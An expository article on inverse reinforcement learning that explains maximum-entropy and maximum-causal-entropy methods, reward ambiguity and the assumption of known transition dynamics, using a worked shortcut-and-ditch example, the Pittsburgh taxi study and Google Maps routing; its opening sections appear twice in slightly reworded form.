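# Maximum-entropy and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and the assumption that the dynamics are known

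## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and where the transition model enters

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. An observer records the states the agent encountered and the actions it took, and an algorithm searches for a reward function under which those actions make sense. A reward function assigns a numerical score to states and actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the reward and the algorithm finds behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. The observed agent is conventionally called the expert, even if it performs badly, and the inferring algorithm is called the learner.

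Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it two years later. Economists had by then spent about a decade on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, which infers people's preferences from their decisions over time. Applications of inverse reinforcement learning range from helicopter aerobatics to road navigation. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) cite Google Maps as the largest published application that they know of. Engineers there fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

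The value of most actions depends on what they lead to. A driver who avoids a short road may dislike the road itself or fear where it ends, and the avoidance looks the same in both cases. To infer a reward from actions, the learner therefore needs a model of their consequences. Most derivations make the known-dynamics assumption, which is that the learner starts with the correct probability of every outcome of every action. In practice, somebody has to estimate those probabilities, and the estimate may be wrong.

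### Markov decision processes

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The transition model P(s'|s,a), also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

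*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists three conventions for the reward: it can depend on a state, on a state and an action, or on a state, an action and the next state. The choice matters more in the inverse problem than in the forward one, because a reward function with more inputs gives the learner more ways to explain the same behaviour.

A policy π(a|s) is a rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onwards under its policy. The Q-function splits that value up by the first action:

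Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

where the sum runs over all possible next states s'. The first term is what the action pays at once. The second is the value of the places it leads to, each weighted by its probability. An optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q in every state, so for such an agent V(s) is the largest of the Q(s,a). Anyone who has r and P can compute these quantities by starting from an arbitrary guess at V and applying the equation over and over. With γ below 1, each round shrinks the worst error by at least the factor γ, and the guesses settle on a single answer.

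### The inverse problem and its inputs

The problem first appeared in print in Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates it as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) specifies a model of the physical environment "(including the agent's body)". In an MDP, the model of the environment is the transition model, so the problem statement has included the known-dynamics assumption from the start.

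The transition model has remained part of what the learner is given. The basic question in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is which reward makes a given policy optimal in a known environment. Arora and Doshi's diagram of the classical procedure includes fully known transition probabilities in the learner's prior knowledge, though they also review methods for an incomplete model. In the formal definition in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), the learner still has access to the transition function and lacks only the reward.

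Even with a perfect transition model, the problem inherently has no unique answer, a difficulty usually called reward ambiguity. If the reward is zero everywhere, or any other constant, every policy earns the same total, so the expert's policy is optimal whatever the expert did. Multiplying any reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell first characterised the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, later called the feasible reward set, and then proposed heuristics for choosing one. They preferred the reward that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the alternatives, which rules out the all-zero solution and makes the search a linear programme. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but nothing in the data favours it.

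## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and where the transition model enters

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to work out what it wants. An observer records the states the agent encountered and the actions it took, and an algorithm searches for a reward function, a numerical score for states and actions, that would explain those actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the reward and the algorithm finds behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. The observed agent is conventionally called the expert, even if it performs badly, and the algorithm that infers the reward is called the learner.

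Stuart Russell proposed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it two years later. Economists had by then spent about a decade on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, which infers people's preferences from their decisions over time. Applications range from helicopter aerobatics to road navigation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Its model of route preferences has 360 million parameters and was fitted to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

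The value of most actions comes from what they lead to. A driver who avoids a short road may dislike the road itself or fear where it ends, and the avoidance looks the same in both cases. To infer a reward from actions, the learner therefore needs a model of their consequences. Most derivations make the known-dynamics assumption, which is that the learner starts with the correct probability of every outcome of every action. In practice, somebody has to estimate those probabilities, and the estimate may be wrong.

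### Markov decision processes

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ. The transition model, also called the dynamics, gives the probability P(s'|s,a) of each next state s' after action a in state s. The discount factor shrinks a reward for every step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

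In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) list three conventions for what a reward depends on: the state, the state and action, or the state, action and next state. In the inverse problem, a reward that depends on more of these variables gives the learner more ways to explain the same behaviour.

A policy π(a|s) is a rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onwards under its policy. The Q-function splits that value up by the first action:

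Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

where the sum runs over all possible next states s'. The first term is what the action pays at once. The second is the value of the places it leads to, each weighted by its probability. An optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q in every state, so for such an agent V(s) is the largest of the Q(s,a). Anyone who has r and P can compute these quantities by starting from an arbitrary guess at V and applying the equation over and over. With γ below 1, each round shrinks the worst error by at least the factor γ, and the guesses settle on a single answer.

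### The inverse problem and its inputs

The problem goes back to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Ramachandran and Amir restated it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the last of these as a model of the physical environment "(including the agent's body)". In an MDP, this model is the transition model, so the problem statement assumed known dynamics from the start.

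Definitions of the inverse reinforcement learning problem still treat the transition model as known. The basic question in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is which reward makes a given policy optimal in a known environment. Arora and Doshi include fully known transition probabilities in the learner's prior knowledge in their diagram of the classical procedure, though they also review methods for an incomplete model. In the formal definition in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), the transition function is available and only the reward is unknown.

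Even with a perfect transition model, the problem has no unique answer, a difficulty usually called reward ambiguity. If the reward is zero everywhere, or any other constant, every policy earns the same total, so the expert's policy is optimal along with all the others. Multiplying any reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, which later work calls the feasible reward set, and proposed heuristics for choosing one of them. The paper preferred the reward that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. This rule excludes the all-zero solution and turns the search into a linear programme, but it is a tie-break with no basis in the data.

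### The shortcut example

Suppose a driver comes to a junction with two ways home. The safe road carries a penalty of 3 for time and fuel, which the learner knows. The shortcut itself carries no penalty, but with probability q = 0.1 the car ends up in a ditch, and getting out carries a penalty d = 20. The learner does not know d and must infer it. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and the driver receives no further reward or penalty after reaching home.

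The equation for Q gives −3 for the safe road. For the shortcut, it gives 0 now, plus 0.1 × (−20) for the ditch and 0.9 × 0 for a clean run, for a total of −2. A strictly optimal driver therefore takes the shortcut every time. From that record, the learner could conclude only that qd is at most 3, so with q = 0.1 the penalty d lies between 0 and 30. This wide interval is the feasible reward set for this problem.

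Real drivers are less consistent, and most modern methods put the inconsistency to use. They assume softmax choice, a rule under which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a')

with the sum running over all actions a' open to the agent in that state. Better actions are likelier, near-ties come out close to even, and large mistakes are rare. It follows that the log-odds between two actions, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, equal the difference between their Q-values. At the junction the log-odds of the shortcut are −qd − (−3) = 3 − qd = 1, and the driver takes it 73.1 percent of the time. A learner that observes this frequency and has the right q can run the sum backwards: log-odds of 1 mean qd = 2, and dividing by 0.1 gives d = 20. Because the driver sometimes takes the worse road, the learner gets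 a number where the perfect driver left it an interval.

Researchers justify the softmax rule in different ways. Ramachandran and Amir treat departures from the best action as error, and multiply Q by a parameter that expresses how much confidence the learner has in the expert's ability. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the agent always takes the best option but also cares about things the observer cannot see; if those hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme-value distribution), the choices look like softmax from outside. Maximum-entropy methods reach the same formula by another route. They and the economists also change the value of a state to match, replacing the maximum over actions by a logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

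V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

This and the equation for Q together form the soft Bellman equation. The driver makes only one decision, so the two definitions of value give the same numbers for the shortcut.

Under the softmax rule, doubling every reward doubles the log-odds of the driver's choices, but doubling the noise level as well leaves them unchanged. Choices alone therefore determine rewards only relative to the noise level. In the example, the learner is given a noise level of 1, which fixes the scale of the rewards.

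### What a choice can and cannot reveal

The penalty d and the probability q enter the driver's log-odds only as a product. A penalty of 20 with probability 0.1 gives 73.1 percent, as does a penalty of 4 with probability 0.5 or a penalty of 200 with probability 0.01. Observing the same choice on a thousand more trips would give a more precise estimate of the product, 2, but would not separate d from q. The inferred d therefore depends on the q the learner assumes, and a wrong q yields a wrong penalty that fits the choices just as well as the true one.

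The same holds in general, because the reward and the transition probabilities affect the expert's policy only through Q. For 10 states and 2 actions, Rawat and Rust's formula gives 211 unknown numbers in the discount factor, the rewards and the transition probabilities, while the policy supplies 10. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that observed choices throughout economics may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel behaviour, adds that an analyst must also settle which options the traveller had and what source of noise to assume before inferring payoffs from choices.

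### Three kinds of dynamics

So far, the single number q has stood for three different things, which most papers treat as one. The true dynamics are how often cars on the shortcut actually end up in the ditch. The learner's model of the dynamics is the figure the algorithm uses. The expert's believed dynamics are the risk the driver had in mind at the junction.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) treats the expert's belief about the dynamics and the real dynamics as separate unknowns. The learner has to estimate both, along with the expert's reward, from demonstrations, which are records of the expert's states and actions. The expert chooses actions based on its belief about the dynamics, and the real dynamics then determine which states follow. For example, a log of trips that includes the accidents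 would let the learner estimate how often the shortcut ends in the ditch, but a driver who has never had an accident there may believe the risk is very different.

There is good reason to expect people to have mistaken beliefs about dynamics. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, cite a classic finding that human judgements about projectiles are closer to Aristotelian physics than to Newton's, since people tend to underestimate inertia. They had 12 participants play Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a landing craft, and fitted a model of the dynamics the players seemed to believe in. This model explained the players' actions better than the game's real dynamics did. Most inverse methods assume that the believed and real dynamics are the same, and Reddy and colleagues showed in a simulated grid world that a standard maximum-entropy method fails to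 recover the reward of an expert whose beliefs are mistaken. Twelve people playing one game are too little evidence to say how large the gap between believed and real dynamics usually is, though everyday experiences such as skidding on ice leave little doubt that it exists. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) similarly treats a simulated forager as acting sensibly given its own, possibly wrong, understanding of the task.

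The known-dynamics assumption is only that the learner's model matches the truth. A second assumption, which economists call rational expectations, is that the expert's beliefs match the truth too. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong assumption. The learner needs the q that the driver used, even if it was wrong, to infer the driver's reward, but it needs the true q to drive well afterwards. A single transition model can serve both purposes only when both assumptions hold.

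### Why the reward is worth having

A learner could copy the driver without inferring a reward, by recording that the driver takes the shortcut 73.1 percent of the time and doing the same. The reason to infer a reward is transfer, which means applying what was learned to an environment other than the one where the learner observed the expert. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that even a slight change in the transition noise can make a copied policy useless, whereas the learner can still use the reward to compute a new policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) also motivates reward inference as a way to predict what the agent will do under different conditions.

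If rain softens the verge and q rises to 0.2, then with d = 20 the shortcut has a Q-value of −4, against −3 for the safe road. The log-odds of taking the shortcut fall to −1, so the driver takes it only 26.9 percent of the time. We can predict this change from the penalty but not from the old frequency of 73.1 percent.

But transfer also exposes a form of reward ambiguity that softmax choice leaves standing. (The all-zero reward is no longer a solution, since it would predict an even split.) Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

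r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s)

Along any path, h subtracts at each step what it added at the previous one, so the values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount and the policy does not change. Researchers call this potential-based shaping. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is essentially the only remaining ambiguity for a fixed transition model and discount factor. But the formula depends on the transition model, so two rewards that produce the same policy under one set of dynamics can produce different policies under another.

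In the example, let h be −20 in the ditch and 0 everywhere else. The new reward has no penalty for the ditch but a penalty of 2 for choosing the shortcut. In dry weather it fits the driver's behaviour exactly as well as the true reward does. In the rain it still gives log-odds of 1 in favour of the shortcut, so a robot that planned with it would keep taking the shortcut, for an average true reward of −4, when the safe road gives −3.

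Observing the driver in both dry and wet weather would determine both d and the upfront charge k. The equations are 3 − k − 0.1d = 1 in the dry and 3 − k − 0.2d = −1 in the wet, so k = 0 and d = 20. Rawat and Rust credit *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* with the general result that two environments with sufficiently different transition laws identify the reward up to a constant. The solution for k and d is correct only if the driver acted on risks of 0.1 and 0.2.

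## Maximum-entropy inference: the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Many rewards explain the same demonstrations equally well, so a learner needs a rule for choosing among them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used the principle of maximum entropy from statistical physics, which selects the most uncertain of all the probability distributions that agree with the data, because any other adds assumptions that the data do not support. They tried the rule on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. A correction followed two years later, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the corrected method the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

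### Matching features

A path ζ is one sequence of states and actions, such as a taxi's trip from the airport to a hotel. Every state has features, which are numbers that describe it. For a road segment these might be its length, its speed class and the kind of turn that leads into it. Adding up the features along a path gives a list of totals, f(ζ). Ziebart and colleagues assume that the reward of a path is a weighted sum of these totals:

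reward(ζ) = θ·f(ζ)

The learner knows the features and has to find the weights θ.

Averaging the totals over all demonstrations gives the observed feature expectations, f̃. The learner then looks for a probability distribution over paths with the same averages:

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃

The argument for matching averages goes back to Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng in 2004. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, two ways of driving with the same feature expectations earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the taxi drivers' average mileage on each kind of road and average number of each kind of turn therefore does as well as they do by their own standards, even if it doesn't know what those standards are. However, many distributions over routes have the right averages, and some of them favour particular routes without any basis in the features.

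### From entropy to path probabilities

The entropy of a distribution over paths is −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ). It is highest when all paths are equally likely. To maximise it while matching the features, attach a multiplier to each constraint (θ for the features, λ for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1) and look for the peak of

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + λ(Σ P(ζ) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0, and hence

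P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ), the partition function, is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all paths. The multipliers on the features have become the reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path that is better by 1 is e, or about 2.7, times as likely. This is softmax choice applied to whole routes.

The same weights maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, which gives a practical way to find them. The log-probability of a path is θ·f(ζ) − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of f under the model. The gradient of the log-likelihood, per demonstration, is therefore the observed feature totals minus the expected ones:

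∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ − Σ D(s) f(s)

Here D(s) is the expected number of visits to state s per trip under the model. If the taxis make fewer left turns than the model predicts, the next gradient step lowers the reward for left turns. When actions have deterministic outcomes, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is a global maximum, so gradient ascent leads to the weights that maximize it.

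### The backward and forward passes

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so computing D(s) by listing them all is infeasible. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute it with two sweeps through the states.

The backward pass starts at the destination, where Z = 1, and works outwards. For each state and action it computes

Z(s,a) = exp(r(s)) Σ P(s'|s,a) Z(s')

and then adds up the actions, Z(s) = Σ Z(s,a). Z(s) is the combined weight of all the paths that lead onwards from s. The transition model enters here directly, as P(s'|s,a). The ratio π(a|s) = Z(s,a)/Z(s) then gives the probability of each action. That division needs no transition probabilities of its own, but both of the numbers in it depend on them.

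The forward pass puts the driver at the start of the trip and follows the policy:

D(s', t+1) = Σ D(s,t) π(a|s) P(s'|s,a)

with the sum running over all states s and actions a. The transition model enters again. Adding D(s,t) over all time steps gives D(s), and with it the gradient.

Each update of the weights thus uses the transition model twice, first to work out which actions a driver with those weights would choose and then where those actions lead. The observed totals f̃ come from the recorded trips, so they reflect the real transitions even if the learner's model does not.

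### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They fitted the traces to a road map, split them into about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30 percent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

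The map had more than 300,000 states, one per road segment, and 900,000 actions, one per possible move at an intersection. Twenty-two features described road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. The same set of weights applied to all drivers and destinations. To save computing time, the learner compared each real route with a limited set of reasonably good routes instead of every possible one.

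The comparison included three other approaches. One predicts the fastest route. Maximum margin planning looks for weights under which the demonstrated route scores better than every alternative by a clear margin. The action-based model, which Ramachandran and Amir had used, applies the softmax rule separately at every intersection, with Q set to the value of the best route after each turn. Ziebart and colleagues also used the costs that the action-based model had learned to predict the route with the lowest total cost.

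| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched | Average log-probability of a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model beat the others on every measure, at the 1 percent level of significance. Judging by the gap in log-probability, it gave a typical real route about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did. It beat the action-based model by only 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points in distance matched, and the fastest route, which involves no learning about preferences, already matched 72 percent. The model's 78.79 percent is the average share of a trip's distance that it predicted correctly, although Rawat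 and Rust describe the result as predicting nearly 80 percent of paths correctly. Only 52.98 percent of trips matched over at least nine-tenths of their length.

A distribution over routes can also be used with Bayes' theorem to guess a taxi's destination from the first part of its trip. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used the taxi data in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* to predict the next turn, the route and the destination.

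The road map in this study is known and its transitions are deterministic. Turning onto a segment always leads to that segment, so every P(s'|s,a) is 0 or 1 and can be determined from the map. The results are good evidence that the method finds useful weights under these conditions, but they don't show how well it works with an estimated transition model.

Real taxi drivers face uncertain outcomes, such as traffic jams and ice. Ziebart and colleagues mention that drivers weigh safety and stress against time, and on a deterministic map such concerns can appear only in the reward. They suggest adding weather to the features, so that the model could explain why drivers avoid a steep road in winter. The shortcut example shows the risk of this. If the shortcut always leads home on the learner's map, the learner can explain the driver's 73.1 percent only by giving the shortcut itself a penalty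 of 2, because 3 − 2 = 1. This is the shaped reward that fitted the driver in dry weather but kept the robot on the shortcut in the rain.

### Label bias

Ziebart and colleagues also had a theoretical objection to action-based models. Suppose that three routes from A to B are equally good, and that two of them share their first road. At A, the driver in an action-based model chooses between two roads whose best continuations are equally good, and takes each half the time. Trips on the shared road split evenly again at the next fork, so the three routes get 50, 25 and 25 percent of the trips. On the way back from B, the forks come in a different order, so the percentages can change even though the routes are the same. In larger networks, the best route may not be the most probable one. Researchers who label sequences of words had already met this problem and called it label bias.

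The maximum-entropy model gives each of the three routes a probability of one-third because the value of the shared road counts both of the routes beyond it. If each route is worth r, the shared road is worth log(exp r + exp r) = r + log 2, and the extra log 2 doubles the odds of taking it.

Routes with equal rewards then have equal probabilities, but people may not choose that way. Drivers who notice the second fork only on reaching it would split 50, 25 and 25 percent among the three routes, as the action-based model predicts. Which model is better depends on how far ahead drivers compare their options.

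### Random outcomes in the 2008 model

The 2008 paper also offers a formula for actions with random outcomes. Imagine drawing the outcome of every action in advance, and call one complete set of outcomes o. Once o is fixed, nothing is random and the path formula applies. Averaging over all the sets of outcomes that are compatible with a path gives

P(ζ) = Σ P(o) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ,o)

There are far too many possible o for this to be practical. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, and that the partition function is the same for every o. The formula then shrinks to

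P(ζ) ≈ exp(θ·f(ζ)) Π P(s'|s,a) / Z(θ)

where the product runs over the transitions in the path. This is the version behind the two passes.

The shortcut example breaks both assumptions. The safe road has weight exp(−3) = 0.0498. The shortcut has two possible paths, a clean run with weight 0.9 × exp(0) and a trip into the ditch with weight 0.1 × exp(−20), so its total weight is

0.9 + 0.1 × exp(−20) ≈ 0.9

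and its probability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.0498), or 94.8 percent. The driver actually takes it 73.1 percent of the time. A larger penalty does not help, because the ditch already contributes almost nothing to the total. With no penalty at all the formula gives 95.3 percent, and with an infinite one 94.8 percent. To get down to 73.1 percent the shortcut's weight would have to fall to exp(−2) = 0.135, and the clean run alone keeps it at 0.9.

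Part of the error comes from treating the partition function as constant. In the example, it is 1.050 if the shortcut is clear and 0.050 if the driver would end up in the ditch, a 21-fold difference. But the full average over outcomes, which gives the shortcut a probability of 85.7 percent, is also wrong. It describes a driver who knows before choosing whether the shortcut will be clear, and who takes it 95.3 percent of the time when it is and almost never when it is not.

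A learner cannot infer the penalty d from this model, even with the correct q. The driver ends up in the ditch on 7.3 percent of all trips, but the published forward pass predicts about 9.5 percent. Every gradient step therefore raises d, and no value of d closes the gap.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the original argument for random transitions heuristic and supply a rigorous one. They show that, among all distributions over paths that match the features, the formula gives the one closest to the environment's own dynamics. They define closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. They also found that the published passes only approximate the model's visit counts when transitions are random, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. They derived an exact algorithm,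 which improved reward learning in their experiments.

Exact computation still gives the wrong penalty in the shortcut example. In the model's distribution over paths, a driver with d = 20 who takes the shortcut ends up in the ditch about twice in ten billion trips, as if drivers could choose how chance events turn out. To match how often drivers actually end up in the ditch, the exact algorithm infers a penalty of only d = 0.29. The true value is 20, but the same formula leads to an unlimited penalty with the approximate algorithm and a negligible one with the exact algorithm.

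### Maximum causal entropy

In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009) extended the route model to random dynamics by averaging over future states. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) explained what was wrong with this averaging and changed the quantity to be maximised.

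Their diagnosis can be seen in the value the 2008 model assigns to an action, which, apart from the immediate reward, is log Σ P(s'|s,a) exp V(s'). This is the value for an agent who can choose the next state but has −log P(s'|s,a) subtracted from its reward for doing so. In the shortcut example, the driver loses −log 0.9 = 0.105 and can then ignore the ditch. Gleave and Toyer give a more extreme example, in which a safe path leads to a reward of 1 and a risky path leads to either 1 or −100 with equal probability. If the discount factor is small enough to make the longer safe path unattractive, the model predicts that the agent will take the risky path, although its average reward is −49.5.

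The source of the problem is that the entropy of a whole path has two parts. One is the unpredictability of the agent's actions, and the other is the unpredictability of the environment. As Gleave and Toyer show, maximising the sum favours actions merely because their outcomes are uncertain. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey keep only the first part, the causal entropy:

H = E[−Σ log π(a|s)]

Each action in this sum depends only on the states seen so far. The new problem is to maximise H while matching the observed feature expectations, given the transition model.

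The solution follows from working backwards from the last decision. Write Q(s,a) for the reward of an action plus the average value of where it leads. In state s, the best policy is the one that maximises

Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)]

Setting the derivatives to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a'). Substituting this policy into the sum gives its value, V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a). These are the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation again, but here they follow from the derivation rather than from an assumption about human error.

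The corrected model averages the outcomes' values before taking the exponential, whereas the 2008 model takes the exponential of each value and then averages. The shortcut's average value is −2, so the corrected model reproduces the driver's 73.1 percent, and a learner with the right q can recover d = 20.

Averaging the exponentials never gives a lower value than averaging directly, so the 2008 model can only overestimate the value of risky actions. The two methods agree when every action has a certain outcome, as in the taxi model, so the correction does not change the taxi results.

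The algorithm keeps its backward and forward passes, and both still use P(s'|s,a). Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested it in simulation. In a pursuit game, three agents chased or avoided each other on a four-by-four grid. The learner was given the probability that an attempted move would succeed, which ranged from 0.2 to 1. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better than the older approach. In a helicopter simulator, they produced five poor demonstrations of hovering by adding noise to a good controller. A controller built from the inferred costs then did better than the demonstrations, as measured by the original cost function, while one built with a maximum-margin method did badly. These experiments support the correction, but the learner had the correct dynamics in all of them.

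### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) uses the same family of methods to model routes on a road network with 200 million states. The final model took 1.4 GPU-years to train.

Barnes and colleagues again use a map as their transition model. They define the MDP as "discrete, deterministic, and undiscounted", with road segments as states and turns as actions, and give forbidden moves a reward of minus infinity. Travel time depends heavily on chance, but they treat it as a feature, giving each segment a single duration predicted from past traffic. They say that their techniques extend to other settings, including some with random transitions, but all their route experiments use the deterministic map.

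The reported improvement of 16 to 24 percent refers to how often the recommended route matches the driven route exactly. For driving worldwide the share rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent, compared with a baseline that combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties. The figure for mopeds and scooters comes from a smaller test region of nine metropolitan areas, where the team also compared methods. With the richest reward function, the shares of exact matches were:

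| Method | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 46.82% | 52.20% |
| Action-based | 49.88% | 55.46% |
| Maximum entropy | 50.07% | 54.90% |
| Receding horizon | 50.30% | 55.64% |

The team's own receding-horizon method applies the soft Bellman equation for a fixed number of steps and assumes that the driver takes the best route after that. An unlimited number of steps gives maximum entropy, one step gives the action-based model, and zero steps gives maximum margin planning. With ten steps, the method produced the best routes and trained 70 percent faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may compare all routes up to some distance ahead and simplify beyond it. This is plausible, but the method beat the next-best one by only about 0.2 percentage points, with p-values of 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers.

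The table also somewhat weakens the label-bias objection. The action-based model scores 0.2 points below maximum entropy on cars and 0.6 points above it on two-wheelers. The choice of reward function mattered far more. With the receding-horizon method, going from a linear reward to the richest one raised the driving score from 45.5 to 50.3 percent.

Maximum-entropy training also became unstable when the rewards for roads came close to zero. Longer routes are individually less likely, but there are more of them. If their number grows faster than their probability falls, the partition function, which sums over all routes, is infinite. Ziebart and colleagues had noted in 2008 that this sum can diverge even when every reward is negative. The Google team proved that the loss is finite when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponentiated rewards between segments other than the destination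 is below 1, and infinite when it is above 1.

The results for a few individual roads reveal the most about the known-dynamics assumption. The largest component of the model gives each road segment its own adjustable reward, and these rewards compensate for mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and so gave it a high cost. The model learned a large positive reward that cancelled the cost. In Spokane, the map showed a stretch of road as drivable although flexible posts block it, and the model learned a large negative reward there.

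These corrections are useful for recommending routes but wrong as a description of what drivers want, since the drivers in Spokane were avoiding a road they could not use. Barnes and colleagues chose their additional examples by looking for the largest segment rewards in each region, so the strongest apparent preferences in those places were errors in the map. We cannot tell from a handful of examples how common this is across the network.

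A third case, in Syracuse, resembles the ditch example more closely. A road segment there is sometimes closed, so whether a driver can get through is a matter of chance. A deterministic map can represent that only as a fixed reward on the segment. If the city kept the road open permanently, the correct transition model would change, but the learned reward would still reflect the old closures.

### Assumptions about the model and the expert

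All of these methods need the transition probabilities before they can start. In *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013) include this requirement when they describe the approach as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. Rawat and Rust add that the classic algorithm needs few enough states to enumerate. Later methods replace some of the calculations with samples.

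Feature matching also requires the demonstrations to come from the same dynamics that the learner uses. Suppose the learner's model puts the risk of the ditch at 0.08 instead of 0.1, and the learner sets d by matching the 7.3 percent of trips that end there. The model matches that rate only if the driver takes the shortcut on 91.4 percent of trips, which implies d = 8. If the model puts the risk at 0.05, even a driver who always takes the shortcut would end up in the ditch on only 5 percent of trips. No value of d can then match the 7.3 percent, and gradient updates turn the penalty into a reward that keeps growing.

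Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey met a version of this problem in the pursuit game, where what happens to one agent depends on the estimated policies of the others. They replaced the observed feature totals with the totals that the observed actions would produce under the estimated model. For a learner that assumes a risk of 0.08, this gives d = 25, which is still the wrong penalty but again matches the driver's 73.1 percent. Gleave and Toyer point out that feature matching and maximum likelihood are equivalent only if the demonstrations follow the transition model, which a finite sample does only approximately. A few unlucky trips can therefore distort the observed totals even when the learner's model is right.

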